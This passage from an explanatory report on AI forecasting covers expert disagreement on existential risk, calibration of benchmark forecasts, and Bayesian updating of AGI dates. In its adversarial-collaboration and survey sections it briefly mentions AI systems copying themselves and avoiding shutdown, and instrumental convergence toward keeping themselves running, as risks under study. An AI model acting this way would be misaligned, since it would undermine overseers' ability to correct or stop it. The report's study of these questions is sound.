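Only 12 to 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, and only five of them specialised in AI. These are also final forecasts, so they don't show whether the groups' dates were further apart before the discussion. But they do show that people can disagree widely about the dangers of advanced AI and much less about whether it will arrive this century.

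### An adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive method, an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the study. The Institute recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The worried participants were all specialists, whom the Institute found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study.

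For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, which the Institute defined as human extinction or a collapse so severe that the world's population or economy would stay tiny for at least a million years.

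The median forecast fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Even the drop in the concerned group had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Of the six members who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. The participants weren't necessarily being stubborn, either. Most probably knew the main arguments before they joined, and people who have already taken an argument into account have no reason to change their forecast when they hear it again. The Institute also chose people because they disagreed strongly, so their views may have been firmer than most.

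The participants' main task was to find *cruxes*, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves without help and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments about AI but said a real demonstration would influence them. Concerned participants would worry less if several more years passed without one.

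Even so, participants' answers implied that settling this question would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Other cruxes mattered mostly to one side. The concerned group's strongest cruxes were about research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its capabilities, though often debated, weren't strong cruxes for either group.

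An invented example helps explain why good cruxes are so hard to find. Kofi gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and Lena gives it 1%, so they are 19 points apart. Both think there is a 50% chance that evaluators will find a dangerous ability by 2030. If they find one, Kofi will move to 30% and Lena to 1.8%. If they don't, Kofi will move to 10% and Lena to 0.2%. The gap will be either 28.2 points or 9.8, which average 19, so although both will learn something, they can't expect to end up closer on average.

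Kofi and Lena can expect their forecasts to converge only if they disagree about what will happen by 2030. Suppose Kofi thinks the discovery is 80% likely and Lena thinks it is 20% likely. With the same starting forecasts as before, Kofi might move to 22.5% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, and Lena to 4.2% or 0.2%. The gap shrinks either way, because one of them will have been surprised. The Institute found that different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of the groups' actual disagreement, at least on the questions it examined. The groups disagreed mostly about what would happen later, which no early result could settle.

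The Institute concluded that the disagreement was often connected to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. The two groups drew their base rates from different parts of history. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which made the rapid extinction of humanity seem unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones after arriving, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

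These conclusions are plausible, but they rest on 22 people and on the explanations they gave for their own views. The researchers say the results don't show how much of those views comes from explicit reasoning, from worldviews that are hard to put into words, or from motives unrelated to evidence. Participants also thought it would be highly informative to learn whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. This could reflect deference, but the researchers think it more likely that participants would take such a change as a sign that something surprising had happened.

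The two groups disagreed about risk but largely agreed that highly capable AI would arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The groups could still disagree by decades about the year. The Institute also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, and the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that people would remain necessary for many less common tasks.

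### Doubt within forecasters and disagreement between them

The adversarial collaboration chose participants for their opposing views, whereas LEAP recruited more broadly. Murphy and colleagues used the ranges LEAP's panellists gave to separate each expert's uncertainty from disagreement between experts. On the questions that allowed people to express uncertainty, 49% of the total variation came from uncertainty within forecasters and 51% from disagreement between them.

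Statisticians measure this kind of variation by squaring distances from the average. For example, two panellists might forecast the share of working hours in which people will use AI. One expects 20% and the other 40%, each with a standard deviation of ten points. The variation within each forecast is 10² = 100. Each forecast is also ten points from their joint average of 30%, so the variation between them is 100 as well, and each accounts for half of the total. If the second panellist expected 60% instead, the variation between them would be 400, or 80% of the total.

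The actual split of 49% to 51% means that about half the variation would remain even if all the experts agreed on their central forecasts. The other half probably comes from a mix of different starting beliefs, different information and different readings of the question, which the calculation can't separate. The experts disagree widely. A quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10%. But the split is an average over questions about subjects such as drugs, electricity use and investment. The split for the date of AGI could be different, and it also depends on the curves the analysts fitted to each person's answers.

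### Familiarity with safety arguments and general optimism

The main results of two recent surveys of AI researchers don't address which attitudes go with early or late dates for transformative AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and how they reacted to its arguments. The experts fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as keeping themselves running.

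The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts. Field suggests that people who want to communicate about AI safety should therefore start by explaining these concepts. That would help if unfamiliarity caused the lack of concern, but it is just as possible that being worried leads people to read about the subject. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their minds, which gives some reason to doubt that explanations would help. How worried someone is about AI also doesn't show when she expects transformative AI to arrive.

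*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the other, much larger survey, in which a team at University College London questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The researchers' most common worries were misinformation (77%) and the use of personal data without consent (65%). In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the survey team reports that only 3% were concerned about existential risk, with no difference between universities and industry, though more researchers worried about controlling advanced AI.

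The survey also asked whether AI research would inevitably lead to AGI. Tech Brew reports that 51% agreed and 24% disagreed, but the question didn't mention a date. A researcher who expects AGI in 2030 and one who expects it in 2300 could both have agreed, so the answers can't show whether optimists expect it sooner.

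## How accurate and well calibrated have experts and superforecasters been about AI?

People who predicted human-level AI in the field's early decades expected it too soon. Since 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated near-term progress, such as AI systems' scores on mathematics and programming tests. In the XPT, superforecasters underestimated those scores more than AI experts did, though the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The results so far are too few and too closely related to show whether either group is well calibrated about AI.

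### Early predictions

In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 computers would pass for a person in conversation 30% of the time, in what is now called the Turing test. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote that human-level AI would arrive very soon. By 2012 the dates of 15 predictions in the MIRI dataset had passed without human-level AI arriving. According to Armstrong and Sotala, most of the 15 were made before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when funding and enthusiasm for the field collapsed.

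All 15 predictions that had come due by 2012 were wrong because nobody had built human-level AI by then, while a prediction for 2040 could not yet fail. Near dates therefore had a poor record for half a century, but this doesn't mean that the people who gave them were worse forecasters than those who gave distant dates, which may turn out to be just as far off by being too late.

The failed predictions had much the same spread of waiting times as the rest of the dataset, in which about a third put AI 16 to 25 years away. If someone in 1965 and someone in 1990 both said 20 years, the expected date had slipped from 1985 to 2010. Armstrong and Sotala thought newer predictions might well suffer from the same biases as the failed ones. Fifteen failed predictions are not much evidence, but this comparison doesn't depend on the mislabelled column that spoiled their comparison of experts with non-experts.

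They also had a more general reason to expect poor forecasts. Research on professional judgement suggests that experts do best on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, especially if they can break the task into smaller problems. An AI researcher who predicts when human-level AI will arrive may wait decades to find out whether she was right, and she can't practise on earlier cases. The prediction is even harder if human-level AI requires new insights as well as more work and money. Video-game studios often miss their release dates, but seldom by a very large margin, whereas mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis.

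Questions about the next year or two of AI progress avoid some of these difficulties, because forecasters soon learn the answers.

### The XPT's first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores participants on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by mid-2025. These questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that participants assigned in 2022 to what AI systems later achieved.

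| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

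If each figure is the chance of a result at least as good as the actual one, a well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% over many such questions, because results would be above her median as often as below it. Both groups were below 50% on all four questions, and the superforecasters were far below.

An earlier, smaller experiment had a similar result. Sarma and colleagues report that Jacob Steinhardt tracked AI experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Both groups underestimated progress on benchmarks including MATH, where actual scores were among the highest forecasters had considered possible.

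The AI experts' higher probabilities don't prove that they understood the technology better, because optimism about one's own field helps accuracy when progress is fast. Specialists were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, where progress was slow and optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

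Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If each group's scores followed a bell curve, a random member of the most accurate group would beat a random member of the least accurate group about 55% of the time. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament.

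Individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, and such questions favour simple methods. But a forecast of no change would not have worked for the MATH benchmark, where scores rose much faster than participants expected.

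The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change method, but none that it beat trend extrapolation. A median helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the right answer is 50 and three people say 30, 48 and 75, they are wrong by about 16 on average, but their median is wrong by only 2. If they say 20, 25 and 30, the median is wrong by 25, the same as their average error. On the AI benchmarks, both groups tended to err in the same direction, so combining their forecasts couldn't remove most of the error.

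### A survey of forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better in a later survey that looked only about a year ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, analysed 421 people's predictions about the state of AI at the end of 2025. The website AI Digest ran the survey and recruited respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter. About three-quarters of them had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, so they were much more optimistic about AI progress than the researchers who answered ESPAI.

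Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The last column of the table shows how many of these ranges did contain it.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
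| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecast for RE-Bench was very close to the actual result, but that result comes from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI notes that other new models might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low. On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code a model starts with and 1 is the level set by human experts. Some respondents predicted scores above 1.82, roughly the highest possible.

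The FrontierMath forecast was close partly because two errors cancelled out. While people were still answering the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24% on FrontierMath in the company's own tests. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Combining the answers gave almost exactly the right number.

Forecasters underestimated performance on Cybench by 20 percentage points. Epoch AI suspects from their written explanations that many judged the tasks to be difficult instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because high scores might suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks. The median forecast for OSWorld was about 13 points too low, although Epoch AI had initially recorded a result of 66.3% and may have checked the ranges against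 that figure.

Revenue was the largest surprise. The survey's baseline was out of date because it used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. A better estimate for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have raised it from $6.4 billion to at most about $19 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its models. Their median forecasts were 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rises happened. If those probabilities were right and the events were independent, the chance of all three happening was 12% (0.60 × 0.65 × 0.30), so the result is far from proof of bias. OpenAI dropped a fourth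 category, persuasion, before forecasts about it could be scored.

The ranges are the most direct evidence on calibration. Across all seven questions, 702 of 906 ranges (77%) contained the result, close to the ideal 80%. But the ranges concern only seven results. If AI companies had earned $18 billion instead of $30.4 billion, many more ranges would have contained the result. Only about a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

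### Milestones in the researcher surveys

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which checked the 2016 ESPAI forecasts about six years later, judged AI researchers more favourably. It concluded that their forecasts for the survey's 32 milestones were, taken together, "just right", even though newspapers had called ChatGPT shocking. AI had started writing high-school essays but could not yet fold laundry or play the video game Angry Birds.

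This is good evidence against the idea that experts always underestimate AI progress, but weaker evidence that they knew which abilities would come first, because an early milestone can offset a late one. Someone who expected robots to fold laundry by 2022 and chatbots to write essays by 2030 would have predicted the right number of milestones but in the wrong order.

Later ESPAI rounds were too pessimistic about AI's progress in programming. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that respondents in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. Respondents in 2023 expected it in 2025, although AI systems could arguably do it already and could certainly do it by 2024.

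The error may be much larger for mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in the December 2024 round the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, though mathematicians may need several years to validate it formally. The LEAP experts were less pessimistic in 2025. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

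But early arrivals are easier to notice than late ones. A milestone with a median date of 2054 can arrive decades early in 2026, but it can't be late until 2054 has passed. A forecaster who gives each of 20 distant milestones a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 should expect two to arrive by then. If exactly two do, they will look decades ahead of the forecaster's median dates, even though the forecasts were right. If eight do, the forecaster was probably too pessimistic. A fair score for the recent ESPAI rounds would compare the expected and actual totals across all milestones, including those AI hasn't reached.

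Some ESPAI forecasts can soon be checked. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave, as a group, at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to do each of these by 2028: build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. If AI did all three before 2028, that alone wouldn't show that the researchers were too cautious, because their probabilities also covered the earlier years.

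### LEAP's early results

AI progress has also outpaced the median forecast on most of the LEAP questions scored so far. For example, in late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

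The test is very small, though. A reader pointed out under the Institute's post that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% means it solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. The median expert's 14% corresponds to about two problems. Todd gives a score of 53%, or eight problems, for the end of 2025, while the Institute says only that the final figure will be at least 33%. The forecast was too low by either account, but each problem changes the score by almost seven points.

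In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best model when the survey opened had a horizon of 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. This was already above the public's median forecast and close to the other two.

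The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. At that rate, starting from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. Yet the median superforecaster expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. All these dates are probably too late unless progress slows considerably.

Todd, a LEAP panellist, lists several other underestimates. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, 32% by the end of 2026, was higher than most, but AI had reached 40% a year before that deadline and 94% by September 2026. Todd isn't a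 neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though he reports his own errors.

He gives two reasons for them. He wasn't sure whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that benchmark scores can grow exponentially. A score that has risen from 2% to 4% may double again to 8%, while a forecaster who assumes steady percentage-point gains would expect 6%.

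Even forecasters with a good record and close knowledge of the field have underestimated AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, came third of the 421 people in the survey of forecasts for 2025. In January 2026 she made predictions for the year, but within weeks her forecasts for software engineering seemed much too conservative, as she writes in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). When she reviewed ten of her predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), about five months before the end of the year, she also doubted her prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though she found that case more ambiguous than she had first thought.

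These checks took place before the forecasts were due, which makes underestimates look more common than they are. A forecast of the highest score by December can turn out to be too low by May, but nobody can know it was too high until the year ends. This bias can't explain results like the one on LiveCodeBench Pro, where the score has already reached the median forecast for 2030.

### Where forecasters expected too much

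Some forecasts of AI progress have been too optimistic. An analyst at Open Philanthropy examined a tournament with cash prizes on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, AI's economic indicators. No one else had thoroughly checked the analysis when it came out.

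In the survey of forecasts for 2025, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven percentage points too high. Some respondents had reasoned that companies were training their models specifically to do well on it, and that scores tend to climb quickly once a benchmark is half solved. Both arguments were sensible, and Epoch AI found no clear reason why scores stopped short of 90%. Forecasters also expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's main problem to be three times what it was. Some thought job losses and safety worries would push the share above 5%.

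The heads of AI companies have tended to predict progress sooner than it came. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. He still considers their forecasts among the better ones, because people who expected little progress were further off. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

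Since 2025, AI revenue has grown faster than almost anyone predicted, but Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in employment or economic output by now. Because revenue is also a real-world effect, these results don't fit a simple rule that forecasters underestimate benchmarks and overestimate real-world effects. Epoch AI suggests that people forecast real-world effects less well partly because they have less good data to extrapolate.

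### Many errors from one cause

Suppose a forecaster gives four events a 10% chance each, and all four happen. If the events are independent and her probabilities are right, the chance of this is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, so she is almost certainly badly calibrated. But if one cause drives all four, they happen together or not at all, and the chance is 1 in 10, so a well-calibrated forecaster would see this fairly often.

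A well-calibrated forecaster would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the XPT's four AI results an average probability as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% if the results were independent, and about a 1 in 10 chance if a single cause determined them all. For the experts' 24.6%, the chances are about 1 in 25 and 1 in 4, respectively. The results were somewhere between these extremes but far from independent, because MATH and the Olympiad both test mathematics and general improvements in language models helped with all four.

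More questions of the same kind don't help much. If the errors on *n* questions all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, their average is about as informative as the average of this many independent errors:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If benchmark questions have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, 20 of them provide about as much information as 1.9 independent questions, and 100 provide just under 2 questions' worth. Epoch AI notes that performance on its five benchmarks was strongly correlated, perhaps because they all partly measure the same general ability. Asking more people doesn't solve this problem either, because they are all forecasting the same events.

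Results from different periods are more useful, because someone who was surprised by language models in 2022 could have adjusted her forecasts by 2025. Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in Steinhardt's experiment, in the XPT and again in LEAP, so a single piece of bad luck is a less plausible explanation. But the survey of forecasts for 2025 is an exception, and the participants in these studies were different people with different views of AI. The evidence suggests that superforecasters and many experts have expected too little progress on benchmarks. Measuring how often events happen when these people give them a probability of 10% would take many more results from unrelated questions.

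### Short-run accuracy and distant dates

The XPT's organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts deserve more trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the main threats to humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlations between accuracy and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero and not statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

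This finding doesn't show that skill is useless for long-run questions, because luck has a large influence on scores from 38 questions and would hide a modest relationship. If the true correlation between skill and a long-run view were 0.3, but luck accounted for four-fifths of the variation in short-run scores, the expected correlation in the data would be only 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. With 169 people the margin of error is about 0.15, so the study would probably miss the relationship. Most of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with AI, and the long-run estimates were of risks rather than dates.

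The survey of forecasts for 2025 allows a more direct comparison with participants' HLMI dates. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate on the benchmarks. Those with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39).

One reason for this is that people disagree about what benchmark scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. An important disagreement between them is over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Two people could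 both have predicted the score of 1.13 on RE-Bench exactly and still give dates for transformative AI 30 years apart. For the same reason, a superforecaster who underestimated progress on MATH isn't necessarily wrong to give a late date for AGI.

Superforecasters have proved their skill over much shorter periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that skill in one subject doesn't necessarily carry over to another. In the XPT, for example, superforecasters matched the experts overall but gave much lower probabilities to the AI results.

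Proven forecasters therefore deserve some trust on questions similar to those they have answered well, particularly when the forecast is the median of many. But their record gives little reason to prefer their AGI dates to those of other well-informed people. Their underestimates of benchmark progress also don't justify automatically moving their AGI dates earlier. In LEAP, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was already slightly earlier than the experts', so the contrast seen in 2022 may not last.

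The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI specialists gave it 9%. If he hasn't, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, both almost perfect. If he has, the scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, both very poor.

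## How should a date move as time passes and evidence arrives?

If a year passes without AGI and a forecaster learns nothing else, her median date should move later, though sometimes by almost nothing. So a forecaster whose date keeps receding isn't necessarily making a mistake. News about AI can move the date in either direction. Probability theory limits the revisions that forecasters should expect to make, although it doesn't determine how strong the news is as evidence. Researchers have used those limits to test whether people change their minds too much or too little.

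### Bayes' rule

*Bayes' rule* shows how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is easiest to use with *odds*, the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the event will happen / chance of the evidence if it won't)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Maya, an invented forecaster, gives HLMI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040, which is odds of 1 to 3. She thinks there is a 60% chance that a robot will be able to wire a new house without help by the end of 2030 if HLMI will arrive by 2040, and a 20% chance if it won't. If such a robot appears, the likelihood ratio is 3 (60 / 20), so her odds become 1 to 1 and her probability rises to 50%. If none appears, the ratio is 1/2 (40 / 80), so her odds become 1 to 6 and her probability falls to 14%.

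A result shouldn't change Maya's forecast, however impressive it is, if she thought it equally likely whether or not HLMI arrives by 2040. She also has to avoid counting the same progress twice. Suppose another company's robot installs the plumbing soon after the first one wires a house. Having seen the wiring, Maya might already have given a plumbing robot a 90% chance if HLMI will arrive by 2040 and 80% if it won't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.125, so her forecast rises from 50% to 53%. If she multiplied her odds by 3 again, it would rise to 75%.

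### Years without AGI

The absence of AGI is also evidence. A forecaster whose only new evidence is that it hasn't arrived should remove the probability she gave to the years that have passed and scale up the rest to total 100%.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving in any year, as long as it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *n* years is 0.97ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 23 years, so in 2026 her median is 2049. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2036, the yearly chance is still 3% and her median is 2059, even though she hasn't changed her mind about AI.

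If she instead thinks that AGI will arrive within 50 years and that each year is equally likely, her median is year 25. After ten years without AGI, 40 equally likely years remain, so her median becomes year 30. The date has moved five years later, but the wait has shrunk from 25 years to 20.

The table compares these two forecasts with two from earlier sections: Ben's bell curve for HLMI, centred on year 45, and Davidson's model with its central starting probability and 70 past failures.

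| Timeline | Median today | Median after ten years without arrival | Wait remaining then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% chance every year | Year 23 | Year 33 | 23 years |
| Equal chance in each of 50 years | Year 25 | Year 30 | 20 years |
| Ben's bell curve | Year 45 | Year 45 | 35 years |
| Davidson's model | Year 369 | Year 389 | 379 years |

Ben saw almost no chance of transformative AI arriving in the first ten years, so he learns almost nothing when it doesn't. In Davidson's model, each failure also lowers the estimated chance of success in later years, so the median date moves two years later for every year that passes.

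Ruling out the early part of a timeline can never make the median earlier. If a forecaster's median date becomes earlier during a year without AGI, she must have had other evidence strong enough to outweigh the effect of that year passing. Forecasters usually have other evidence, because they can see how fast AI systems are improving.

### When a receding date is a mistake

To judge whether a forecaster has revised her dates reasonably, we need to know how she spread her probability at the start, as well as the dates themselves. If the forecaster who considered the next 50 years equally likely still says "25 years away" after ten years, her date has moved by ten years. Without news it should have moved by five, so she should be able to name some bad news that explains the difference. If she still says year 25, she needs some good news. Without it, her chance of AGI by year 25 should have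 fallen from 50% to 37.5%, because only 15 of the 40 remaining years come before that date.

Postponing a date without questioning the theory behind it is also a mistake. Nils, another invented forecaster, is 80% confident that current methods lead straight to AGI. He thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving within ten years if he is right, and a 5% chance if he is wrong. Ten years pass without AGI. By his estimates, the chance of this was 10% if his theory was right and 95% if it was wrong, so his odds on the theory should fall from 4 to 1 to about 0.42 to 1, and his confidence in it from 80% to about 30%. If he remains 80% confident and just adds ten years to the date, he is ignoring his own earlier probabilities.

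*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) calls this the "off-on-timing" defence, in which people whose prediction has failed reply that the event will happen eventually. Another common defence is that it almost happened. Either defence can be true, and someone who always gave AGI a 3% yearly chance could fairly say it may still come. Nils can't say this so easily, because he said the next ten years would probably decide the matter.

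People can also make too much of a few uneventful years. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares two theories about sending weapons to Ukraine. Under the first, each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking Russia into using a nuclear weapon, and under the second there is no chance. Someone who starts with even odds should still give the first theory a 48.5% probability after three new types of weapon and no nuclear strike. Similarly, a few years without AGI are weak evidence against a theory under which AGI had only a small chance of arriving in each of them.

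### Revisions that a forecaster can foresee

Maya can work out in advance how her forecast might change. She gives the wiring robot a 30% chance overall (0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%), so her forecast has a 30% chance of moving to 50% and a 70% chance of moving to 14.3%. Weighted by those chances, the two possible forecasts average 25%, which is her present forecast.

This holds for any evidence she might receive, because her present probability is already the average of the probabilities she thinks she might hold after seeing it. If she expected her probability to average 35% after 2030, she would have good reason to say 35% now. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

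The rule applies to the average revision, so a forecaster may still know which way her estimate will probably move. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who has won an election and is about to open a newspaper. She will almost certainly become slightly more confident, but this is balanced by a 1% chance that her confidence will fall to zero.

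Carlsmith's main subject is the chance that AI with unintended goals will cause an existential catastrophe. He had noticed that many people become more worried whenever a company releases an impressive new model, which makes sense only if the model is better than they expected. His example is a forecaster in 2023 who thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then hypothetical, will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her forecast should already be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). But while GPT-6 is still far away, she may find it hard to imagine how frightened she will be, and guess that even a scary GPT-6 would only raise her estimate to 20%. Her forecast would then be 18%, and she would probably have to make a large revision later that she could have made in advance.

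He thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that developers would build AI advanced enough to cause one. Together these imply that if such AI existed, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8% (0.05 / 0.65). On reflection, he expected to be far more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

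A forecaster should never think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that her probability will become *x* times as large. Someone at 1% who gave herself a 20% chance of later reaching 10% would have an expected future probability of at least 2%, which contradicts her current 1%. By this rule, Carlsmith should have thought in 2021 that his estimate was less than 50% likely to double. He may have received strong evidence soon afterwards, but he thinks he may have been wrong at the start. In that case, he recommends admitting the error and moving straight to the better number, since moving slowly to look consistent would prolong the error.

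Regular swings are suspicious too. A reader of the essay calculated how likely a forecaster should think it is that their own estimate will rise from 20% to 30% and fall back ten times. Each rise has a probability of at most 2/3 and each fall at most 7/8, so the probability of the whole sequence is less than half a percent.

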